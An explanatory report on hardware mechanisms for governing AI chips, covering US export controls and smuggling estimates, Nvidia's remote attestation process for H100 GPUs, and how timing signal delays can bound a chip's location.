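# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI chips: location, attestation and the security they depend on

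## Why governments want to know where AI chips are

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in a computer chip, or in hardware beside it, that report on or limit how people use the chip. Ordinary products already contain them. One on the iPhone blocks unauthorised apps, and Google uses another to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Both examples come from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report proposes also using such features to carry out government policy on the processors that train and run AI systems, an approach it calls on-chip governance. The most immediate use it identifies is enforcing export controls, a government's rules on which goods may go to which foreign buyers.

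Some AI chips get past American export controls, and nobody can say precisely how many. This is the main reason legislators and researchers now discuss chips that can report their location.

### The chips and the export rules

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the market at 80 to 95 percent.

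Analysts measure a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak calculating speed by that of Nvidia's H100, launched in March 2023, and adding up the results. A newer Nvidia chip, the B200, counts as about 2.5 H100s. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, acknowledges that the conversion is crude because it ignores memory. A chip with a low peak speed can still be very good at running a trained model.

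The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the purpose is to preserve an American technological lead by limiting China's access to the hardware that advanced models require. Military use is another concern. In *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network*, the Justice Department describes the H100 and its successor, the H200, as having both civilian and military uses.

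The US export rules have changed several times. The 2022 version limited a chip's calculating speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with two models for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals but had slower connections. The US government banned those in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, with roughly 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power, and sold it in China until April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence. The US lifted that restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the H20. In December 2025 the US government announced that it would let companies sell some of their chips to China, including the H200. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) judges that these sales help Chinese firms train leading models in the short term and do not appear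 to slow China's drive to build its own chips.

An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre may have arrived before a ban or under a licence, so its location is not by itself evidence of a crime. An investigator also has to know which chip it is and how it left the maker.

### From designer to user

Most AI chips sold abroad are American designs, but factories outside the United States make them, and many never pass through an American port. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why this makes it hard to stop diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to an unauthorised place or user. Nvidia typically sells to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build the chips into servers, usually eight to a machine. A server may then go straight to an AI laboratory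 or cloud provider, or pass first through a distributor and one or more resellers, and each sale gives smugglers a chance to divert the chips.

Grunewald and Fist describe a case that the news site The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, and went to a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that any visiting Nvidia staff would find the chips at the location given in the paperwork. Some weeks later the chips were shipped to China.

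The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is responsible for catching chip smuggling. It relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and some inspections abroad. Grunewald and Fist put its enforcement budget at $55 million in 2024, and estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. One BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, which gives sellers a reason not to examine their customers too closely.

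### How many chips go astray

The estimate readers are most likely to see is that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner cites it as one estimate, without saying who made it, and adds that this many chips would fill one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Two published figures come close. ChinaTalk added a 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist to its own simulation for 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, is a better match and very probably the origin. Its median is 466,000 actual chips over the same two years, and Feldgoise mentions Epoch AI's model in the interview.

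Epoch AI's main estimate for the same stock of chips, measured in H100-equivalents, is 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China. This is the most careful public estimate so far, and the way it was constructed shows how little evidence is available.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, from indictments and journalism, and reached about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. No one has measured what share of smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI assumed about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based on research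 on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The export side alone gave a median estimate of roughly 530,000 H100-equivalents.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had counted dozens of dealers. Epoch AI assumed that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips, a range so wide that it barely constrains the estimate, and got a median total of about 700,000 chips. It then drew values at random from all these ranges, many thousands of times, and combined the two sets of totals, giving more weight to the export side.

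| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | chips |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.09 million | chips |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | H100-equivalents |

The rough agreement between the estimates in the table is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's number, and Epoch AI took its dealer model from them. A single new case can also change the estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused Supermicro staff of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

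The Supermicro case and Megaspeed make up nearly nine-tenths of Epoch AI's list of allegations. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could later account for about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate. In December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a wider indictment in the Supermicro case, alleging that a Supermicro co-founder had a broker buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). Some chips may therefore appear on the list twice. At eight chips a server, the order comes to more than 8,000 chips, so the double counting from this transaction would be small, but the indictment suggests that the two schemes were less separate than they seemed in April.

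Other evidence supports the existence of the trade better than it supports any estimate of its size. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* pages, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that works from trade and company records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. That total is far below the estimates, but it covers only shipments that were openly recorded. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls the diversion indisputable and its volume unknown.

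These totals exclude chips outside China that Chinese customers use over the internet. ChinaTalk guesses that this remote use amounts to about a million H100-equivalents, more than twice its figure for smuggling. US rules generally permitted it as of April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Location checks would not detect it, because the chips are where they are supposed to be.

### What a chip could prove

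US officials have hidden location devices in some AI chip shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But these devices can't show where the chips are once someone unpacks them. This limitation has led to interest in tracking the chips themselves, and to the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require checks on where exported chips are.

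These proposals often combine four abilities that a chip can have separately. It can prove its identity, showing that it is the same unit the maker sold to a particular buyer. It can prove which software it is running, so that a remote party can trust, for instance, a report on how much computation was used to train a model. It can prove its location, though this is harder because a chip can't reliably detect where it is; the leading method times the chip's replies to a signal to calculate the farthest away it could be. And it can restrict its own use by slowing down or stopping unless it holds a current permission. Aarne, Fist and Withers call that permission an operating licence and treat it separately from "verification", their term for letting a chip's user make claims that others can check.

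Locating a chip is different from controlling its use. A stolen chip might report its location accurately and still work for the thief, and a chip that needs a licence to run could shut down without revealing where it was. Proof of location also depends on proof of identity, because a timed reply from Kuala Lumpur doesn't show where a chip is if a different chip sent it.

Identifying a chip in turn requires something that nobody can copy. Printed serial numbers can be copied. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee that smugglers warned of an inspection have put duplicates of the right numbers on other servers. The usual solution is a device key, a very large secret number that is different for every chip. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes how the key becomes part of the hardware, inside the "root of trust", the small part of a chip that has to be trusted for every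 other check to work.

The secret key has a matching public key, which the maker can give to anyone. The chip uses the secret key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches that exact message, but cannot feasibly derive the secret key or forge a signature for a different message. The verifier (whoever is checking the chip) includes a new random number in each request, and the chip signs that too, so that nobody can pass the check by replaying an old answer.

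A valid signature shows only that the signer had the chip's key. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract that key. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could then use it to respond to location checks in place of a chip that is actually in Shenzhen.

### Who might cheat

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) observes that here the owner may be the attacker. The owner has physical access to the chip and as much time as the attack takes. Commercial chips seldom have defences against a well-funded attacker with such access. The strength of the defences needed depends on the attacker, and Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings.

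In a minimally adversarial setting, cheats spend little on evading the rules and are very afraid of being caught. An example is a large cloud company with a valid export licence that is tempted to move a few servers to a busier site in a country the licence does not cover. The company depends on Nvidia for next year's chips, so a modest chance of being caught is probably enough to deter it. It is also unlikely to hire people to attack the hardware.

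A covertly adversarial opponent will spend heavily as long as nobody finds out. The buyer behind the Malaysian order is an example, since it paid for a company, a website and a rented hall to look ordinary. Such a buyer might well pay a laboratory to extract a key if the profit on the chips covered the bill. But it has to avoid leaving traces, because it also needs the next shipment.

In an openly adversarial setting, the attacker spends heavily and does not care about being discovered. A government that had decided to break an agreement could give the chips on its soil to its best engineers and refuse entry to inspectors. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest that tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves a lasting mark, could be secure enough where someone can occasionally inspect the chips. If inspectors are shut out, they cannot see the mark, so the chip has to be tamper-proof,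 meaning that an attempt to interfere either fails or disables it.

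## How a chip proves its identity and software

In remote attestation, a device sends a signed report of its identity and software to someone who cannot inspect it in person. A bank can use it to refuse transactions with a computer in an unknown state, and a manufacturer can use it to check a customer's device before sending it a valuable AI model. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported remote attestation since the H100, so AI chips already on sale can prove their identity and what software they are running, at least to someone who trusts Nvidia.

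### Who takes part

Both examples come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), in which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the procedure a common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published the document for information, not as a standard.

The attester is the device that produces the evidence. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict to make a decision, such as whether to let the device onto a network. If an exporter had to check on the chips it had sold, each chip would be an attester, a checking service could be the verifier, and the exporter would be the relying party.

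The verifier depends on two more parties. An endorser, normally the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce trustworthy evidence. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that a healthy device should give. Nvidia fills both roles for its own chips and also runs a verification service. Using another company's verifier does not necessarily remove the dependence on Nvidia. Intel offers one that checks the evidence from Intel processors but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, and it returns an error if that service is down.

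The verdict can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device gets a signed verdict from the verifier and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and passes it to the verifier for a verdict. The second model suits an exporter with doubts about a customer, because the exporter decides when to ask and which verifier to use.

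### From the factory key to the signed report

Each chip gets its own device key at the factory. The manufacturer can generate the key on separate equipment and copy it onto the chip, but then it has to guard the key throughout the process. The chip can instead generate its own key, in which case the private half never leaves it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the manufacturer must still keep track of the public half, or an attacker could substitute their own public key and get the manufacturer to endorse it.

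A signature alone does not prove that a chip is genuine, because anyone can generate a valid pair of keys on a laptop. The manufacturer therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. A verifier can use the manufacturer's public key to check the certificate of any chip the company has made, without keeping a list of chips.

A chip starts its software in layers. A small program fixed in the silicon loads a piece of firmware, which loads a larger piece, and so on. In a measured start-up, each layer computes a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

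Firmware has to be measured before it runs, because altered firmware that ran first could record the hash of the clean version. The earlier layer therefore measures the later one, and either signs the measurement or stores it where the later layer cannot change it. The first layer has no earlier layer to measure it, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that it works correctly. This first layer is the root of trust, and a flaw in it undermines every later measurement.

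Many chips also have secure boot, which prevents the chip from running firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. However, an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature. The verifier can use measurement to find out which version the chip loaded.

The new random number in each request, called a nonce, stops a holder from changing the firmware and then sending a clean report saved earlier. A signed timestamp would also work, but many protected environments have no trustworthy clock of their own.

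A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the request, but the measurements in the report may date from the chip's last start-up, weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values still hold when it signs them.

The signature also protects the report from editing while it travels through the holder's own computer and network. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the reference values, because even in an authentic report, a hash alone doesn't show whether the firmware is good or bad.

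### What Nvidia built, and why

Nvidia added these protections gradually. According to Nvidia, its chips have authenticated their firmware since the V100, and the next two generations brought encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, added measured start-up and a root of trust on the chip. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that the procedure for a single GPU and the contents of the result are the same on the newer Blackwell generation as on Hopper. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for some of the company's network chips and switches.

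The purpose was commercial. Companies that rent computers in the cloud want to process confidential data without the computer's owner being able to read it. A trusted execution environment allows this by isolating part of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the owner's software never has, and detects attempts to alter that memory. Attestation lets the customer check that this protection is in place before sending confidential data.

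A GPU can't provide this alone, because a CPU feeds it data and instructions. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists the Intel and AMD security features that the CPU must have. The customer's software runs on the CPU in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that the physical machine's owner can't look into. The CPU and the GPU each produce a report, and the customer's verifier checks both.

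The two parts also have to exchange data safely. One part can leave encrypted data in a shared area of memory, where the other collects and decrypts it. Blackwell chips can instead use a direct encrypted link, if the main processor also supports it.

Nvidia publishes overviews of the system but few details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) from IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed many of the missing details. They intercepted messages between an H100 and its driver, the software through which the main processor controls the GPU. They also read the parts of the code that Nvidia has released and compared their findings with the company's patents.

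According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia burns the device key into fuses on the chip during manufacture, and nobody can change it afterwards. Several small processors inside the GPU then start in sequence. The first, the Foundation Security Processor, has permanent start-up code that authenticates the processor's firmware. In some servers, a separate security chip also checks this firmware. The Foundation Security Processor then verifies Nvidia's signature on the first firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. That firmware loads and verifies a second, larger piece of firmware. A third processor, SEC2, starts last. They say hardware then prevents anyone from modifying the firmware until the next reset.

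The H100 signs its reports with an attestation key, which is separate from the device key. It calculates this second key pair from the secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, and certifies it with the device key. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so an altered version can't obtain the key that the genuine one uses.

Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor produces the report. Nvidia engineers said in a talk that the Foundation Security Processor does, while the patents describe SEC2 doing it. The researchers consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the part of the chip that users have to trust anyway, but it shows that outsiders have to infer much of how that part works.

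The researchers tested the protected environment by reading every address in the 16-megabyte window through which the main processor normally reaches the GPU's controls. With protection on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, which suggests that the chip hides nearly everything. But 1,042 fields still returned values, and the researchers asked Nvidia to explain them. They also found that some of the information accompanying commands to the GPU was not encrypted, so a hostile operator could learn something about the GPU's activity and perhaps disturb it. These weaknesses affect the privacy and reliability of work on the chip, but they don't give an attacker the key that signs the reports.

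Nvidia's design assumes that an attacker may control the host computer and even unplug the GPU, but will not open the chip package and probe the circuits inside. Attestation also assumes that nobody at the factory kept a copy of the chip's key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists this assumption alongside the assumption that the key is hard to extract later.

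### An H100 answers a request

Suppose an American exporter has sold an H100 to a data centre in Malaysia and wants to know that it is a genuine chip running current firmware. The exporter hires a checking service to act as verifier. Nvidia also supplies a verifier that runs inside the customer's own virtual machine, but the exporter can't rely on it here because the customer is the party under suspicion. To begin the check, the data centre starts a confidential virtual machine with the GPU attached.

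1. The verifier requests the chip's certificates. The H100 supplies two, one for its attestation key and one for its device key. The driver supplies three more, which connect the device key to Nvidia's root certificate, the one that vouches for all the others.
2. The verifier discards the root certificate it received and uses its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks the signature on each certificate and asks Nvidia's revocation service whether the company has withdrawn any of them. An impostor could pass this step with copied certificates, because certificates are not secret.
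3. The verifier sends a new random number and requests a report. The H100 returns up to 64 measurements, the random number and details of its driver and firmware versions, all signed with the attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the chip's certificate. An impostor with copied certificates fails here, because it doesn't have the secret key. The verifier also checks the random number, which exposes an old report.
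5. The verifier reads the version numbers. The driver might be version 550.90.07, and the start-up firmware stored on the card, called the VBIOS, might be 96.00.9F.00.01. It downloads Nvidia's reference file for each version and checks the signatures on those files too.
6. The verifier compares the chip's measurements with the values in the reference files. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.
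7. The verifier sends the exporter a signed result, and the exporter decides whether to accept it.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what such a result contains. The current version has 31 entries for each GPU, including the hardware model, an identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether the random number and the measurements matched, whether secure boot was on, and whether debugging facilities were enabled. Most of the others record whether particular certificates and reference files passed their checks.

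To find out whether the firmware is current, the exporter also has to compare the version numbers the chip reports with a list of versions it accepts. The verifier in this exchange chooses reference files according to the reported versions, so an unaltered old version can match its own reference file and pass. Nvidia can also revoke the certificate behind an outdated reference file, which would then show up in the result.

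A chip can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. Some Hopper chips have a repair feature that permanently switches off faulty memory channels, which changes the chip's measurements. According to an Nvidia advisory, drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognise the change, so repaired chips failed attestation. An agency that treated every failed report as evidence of tampering would have wrongly accused their owners.

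In ordinary use, the customer can mark the GPU as ready after a successful check, and it then begins accepting confidential work. Resetting the marker later stops the driver from loading, according to an Nvidia operations guide. Use of the chip in this mode therefore already depends on attestation, but the customer controls the marker, whereas an operating licence would give that control to somebody else.

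### What a valid report leaves out

Nvidia's result does not show where the chip is, who owns it or what it is being used for. The reasons for these omissions differ, as do the possible remedies.

Ownership is the easiest gap to fill. A certificate shows that Nvidia made the chip, but Nvidia issues one to every chip, including those that smugglers later buy. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same problem for a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The company can solve this with a list of its laptops' keys. An exporter could use a chip registry to record which key went to which buyer. A report would then show that the H100 sold to the Malaysian data centre still exists and works. It would not reveal a private resale, because the new owner could answer requests with the same chip.

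The purpose of a computation is much harder to establish. The GPU's report covers firmware and settings, not the programs that customers run. The main processor's report includes a measurement of the customer's virtual machine, so a verifier who knew in advance what that machine should contain could confirm that the right software had started. But the same training program can produce a translation tool or a system for selecting military targets, depending on the data. Confidential computing is also designed to hide the work from outsiders. In this mode the H100 disables its performance counters, which record how heavily a program uses different parts of the chip, because they could reveal information about the program.

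*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes adding protected meters that would count a chip's operations and sign the total, which could support a claim about the size of a training run. A verifier would have to recognise patterns in the measurements to tell AI work from other work, or training from everyday use, and the paper describes which patterns are reliable as an open research question. A chip's holder could disguise the pattern by adding pointless calculations, or divide the work among several data centres so that no verifier sees all of it.

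Timing also limits what the report can show. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. Because the firmware is locked, an H100 that passes should keep the same firmware until its next reset. But a distant verifier doesn't know when the holder resets the chip, so it would have to keep sending requests, which the holder can ignore. Gu and colleagues note that the design offers no protection against an operator who cuts off the service. If a chip stops responding, the verifier can't tell whether it was smuggled or has a broken network cable.

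Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, point out that Nvidia's attestation system requires data-centre hardware and is unavailable on consumer Blackwell cards, which people also rent out for AI work. They add that the system gives no information about a machine's physical location.

The H100 has no trustworthy way of determining its location, so it can't include one in the report it signs. A report from a chip in Shenzhen has the same kinds of entries as one from a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and both pass the same checks. If the buyer in Malaysia had moved the chip to China, a computer left in the Malaysian data centre could forward each request to the chip and return a valid answer. The forwarding would add a small delay that the verifier could measure.

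## How signal delay bounds a chip's location

Timing a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Brass and Aarne (2024) applied this idea to export controls in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They considered timing the most promising way to check where a chip is, mainly because more familiar methods depend on information that the chip's holder can change.

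### Why satellites and network addresses are weak evidence

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, often to within a few metres. An AI chip with a receiver could sign that position and send it to the verifier. But the chip would also sign a false position if its receiver picked up fake signals, and the holder controls the building around it. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Brass and Aarne cite one demonstration that cost about $200 and another in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

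Even honest holders would have trouble using GPS, because its signals often can't get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out. A rooftop antenna would fix the reception, but the holder would install it and could tamper with it.

Some newer satellite services authenticate their signals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions OSNMA, part of Europe's Galileo navigation system, and Satellite Time and Location. Authentication stops a forger from making up a signal, but not from recording a real one and replaying it somewhere else. The chip may need a secure clock nearby to detect the replay. The paper suggests that satellites could supplement or replace timing over the internet, particularly for data centres close to a restricted country.

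Network addresses are easier to check but no harder to fake. Every device on the internet communicates through a numerical IP address, and companies publish databases that match addresses to places. In August 2026, Ye, Ryan and colleagues compared 113,655 addresses with two of these databases (*Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, 2026). For 6 percent of the addresses, at least one database gave a location that was physically impossible because a device at that address had replied too quickly to be there. Such errors can occur without any attempt to deceive. A chip's holder can also deliberately hide its location by routing its traffic through a computer in a permitted country, so that the verifier sees only that computer's address.

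### From a delay to a distance

A delay-based check uses a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and measures the round-trip time.

Let *T* be the round-trip time, *d* the distance between landmark and chip, and *v* the fastest speed at which the signal could travel. The signal needs at least *d/v* to reach the chip and at least *d/v* to come back. The chip also needs some time to compute its signature, and *p* is the least it could need. So *T* must be at least 2*d/v* + *p*, which rearranges to:

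*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

Detours, busy routers and slow equipment all increase *T*. This raises the calculated limit, which stays true but becomes less useful. The limit also holds if the outward and return trips take different times, because each trip has the same minimum time.

Light in ordinary glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. Because the signal has to go out and back, each millisecond of round-trip time that the verifier can't attribute to processing adds 100 km to the limit on the chip's distance.

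Timing could expose a smuggler who leaves a computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward requests to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. Forwarding over glass fibre adds at least 25 milliseconds to the round trip, so a chip that was really in Kuala Lumpur could answer a landmark there much faster.

The processing allowance *p* has to be no more than the minimum time the chip needs. Subtracting too much makes the distance limit too small and could rule out the chip's actual location, while subtracting nothing is safe and only makes the limit slightly too large. *AI Compute governance: Verifying AI chip location*, a forum post, guesses that signing takes less than a millisecond, which could still change the limit by up to 100 km.

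The landmark should time the round trip with its own clock. Timing a one-way trip would require two synchronised clocks, one of them in the holder's data centre, where an error of one millisecond would shift the limit by 200 km. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security hardware for chips, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that if a chip measures its own distance from outside servers, the owner of a private data centre can impersonate them. The chip then calculates that it is 5 milliseconds from a Google server when it is nowhere near one. Best recommends authenticating the servers' messages as well.

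### A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai

Brass and Aarne give an example in which a Japanese company buys two chips. It installs one in central Tokyo and resells the other to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark to each chip is in Osaka.

These are average delays from WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics*. WonderNetwork measured them between its own servers, not AI chips, so they include no time for signing.

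The one-way signal time between Tokyo and the first chip is 4.665 milliseconds. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip can be at most 933 km from Tokyo. The time between Shanghai and the second chip is 24.24 milliseconds, so that chip can be up to 4,848 km from Shanghai. Brass and Aarne conclude that the first chip is very unlikely to be in China, while the second could be there and needs further investigation.

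Only the first result usefully narrows down the chip's location. A circle with a radius of 4,848 km around Osaka contains Tokyo, Shanghai and most of China, and a chip that really is in Tokyo could produce the same reading if it had a bad connection.

Map distances confirm that the Tokyo chip is outside China, but the margin is small. Shanghai is well outside the 933 km circle, since HappyFares' *Shanghai to Osaka Flight Distance* gives 1,307 km between the Shanghai and Osaka airports. The nearest Chinese territory is much farther north, where China, Russia and North Korea meet on the Tumen River, about 957 km from the centre of Osaka. The circle therefore stops only about 25 km short of China, or a quarter of a millisecond in round-trip time. If the chip had taken half a millisecond to sign its reply and the verifier had not subtracted that time, the limit would have been 983 km and the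 test could not have ruled out the chip being in China.

The 933 km circle also includes part of North Korea. Brass and Aarne acknowledge this in a footnote but argue that a chip there would be extremely unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds because the country has so little connection to the global internet. They do not mention that the circle touches a small stretch of Russia's Pacific coast near Nakhodka, although they count Russia among the restricted countries. If the chip answered a landmark in Tokyo within 2 milliseconds, both doubts would be removed, because the chip would have to be within 200 km of Tokyo, an area that contains only Japan and sea.

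### The choice of signal speed

The Tokyo result also depends on the assumption that no signal travels faster than light does in glass. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit for the same reply rises from 933 km to about 1,400 km. The larger circle includes part of north-east China, such as Shenyang, which is 1,303 km from Osaka according to 1flt's *Shenyang, China to Osaka, Japan*. It also includes Shanghai, where the smuggled chip sits, so the verifier could no longer rule that city out.

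| Assumed top speed | Km per second | Km per millisecond of round trip | Limit for the Tokyo chip | Rules out China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical internet routes | 133,000 | 67 | 622 km | yes |
| Glass fibre, rounded figure | 200,000 | 100 | 933 km | yes, by about 25 km |
| Glass fibre, closer figure | 204,000 | 102 | 952 km | yes, by about 5 km |
| Hollow-core fibre | 294,000 | 147 | 1,370 km | no |
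| Light in a vacuum | 300,000 | 150 | 1,400 km | no |

The usual figure of 200,000 km/s is slightly low. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a study of whether supposedly separate internet routes really are separate, gives 204,000 km/s for standard fibre. That 2 percent difference leaves only about 5 km between the circle and China, which is less than the uncertainty about where in Osaka the server stands. Ye and colleagues allowed a margin of 50 to 300 km for the uncertain positions of their servers, and even 50 km would reverse the conclusion about the Tokyo chip. An agency that ran its own landmarks would know exactly where they were, but relying on a result this close would still be unwise.

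Internet traffic is usually slower than light in glass because cables bend and routers delay data. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier finding that all but 0.04 percent of measured paths were slower than four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum. Using that lower speed would shrink every circle's radius by a third, but a cheat could rent a faster route than the ordinary ones it describes. Unused cable capacity, known as dark fibre, is available to rent in much of the world, and its signals avoid the detours and queues of the public internet. Brass and Aarne put the rent for a line from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdansk, in Poland, at between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a smuggler with a large cluster could afford. Signals in dark fibre still can't travel faster than light in glass, so renting it undermines only the estimates that assume ordinary delays. Ye and colleagues used two-thirds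 of the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for glass, in their tests.

Radio links and laser links between satellites could get past the glass-fibre limit, as could hollow-core fibre, which carries light through air. According to Microsoft's *How hollow core fiber is accelerating AI*, hollow-core fibre is 47 percent faster than standard fibre. Microsoft has used it in several of its cloud regions since 2023 and is expanding production. Physics World reported that researchers at the University of Southampton have made a version that loses 35 percent less light than standard fibre. This should make long cables more practical because the signal needs amplifying less often.

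To imitate the Tokyo chip from Shanghai, a smuggler would still need an almost perfectly straight fast link to Osaka. Even in a vacuum, light takes 4.36 milliseconds to cover the 1,307 km between the airports, which leaves about 0.3 milliseconds in each direction for bends in the route and delays in the equipment. Brass and Aarne add that switching between fibre and radio or laser at both ends causes further delay, which may make the trick impractical. The glass-fibre limit is probably good enough against a commercial smuggler, but a government that can build its own links is harder to defend against.

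A cautious verifier could assume that everyone's signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a limit no one could beat. Brass and Aarne tested this stricter rule on real delays between landmarks and found that it would often fail to clear honest holders whose chips were close by, perhaps in more than half of cases.

Under the vacuum rule, for example, the Tokyo chip has to answer within 3.19 milliseconds one way to prove that it is not in the nearest part of China. Light in glass needs 2 milliseconds to travel the roughly 400 km between Osaka and Tokyo, which leaves 1.2 milliseconds for all other delays. The real connection took 4.665 milliseconds in total, so the chip would have failed the test even though it was in Tokyo.

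### Ruling out a country and finding a chip

A fast reply proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the delay sets only a maximum distance. Transformer's article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip smuggling, as saying that with a timed reply officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

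Real networks can be so slow that distance barely affects the round-trip time. Brass and Aarne found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. At 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time, either result would be consistent with a chip anywhere on Earth. Even a 100-millisecond round trip only places the chip within 10,000 km, an area that covers about half the planet's surface.

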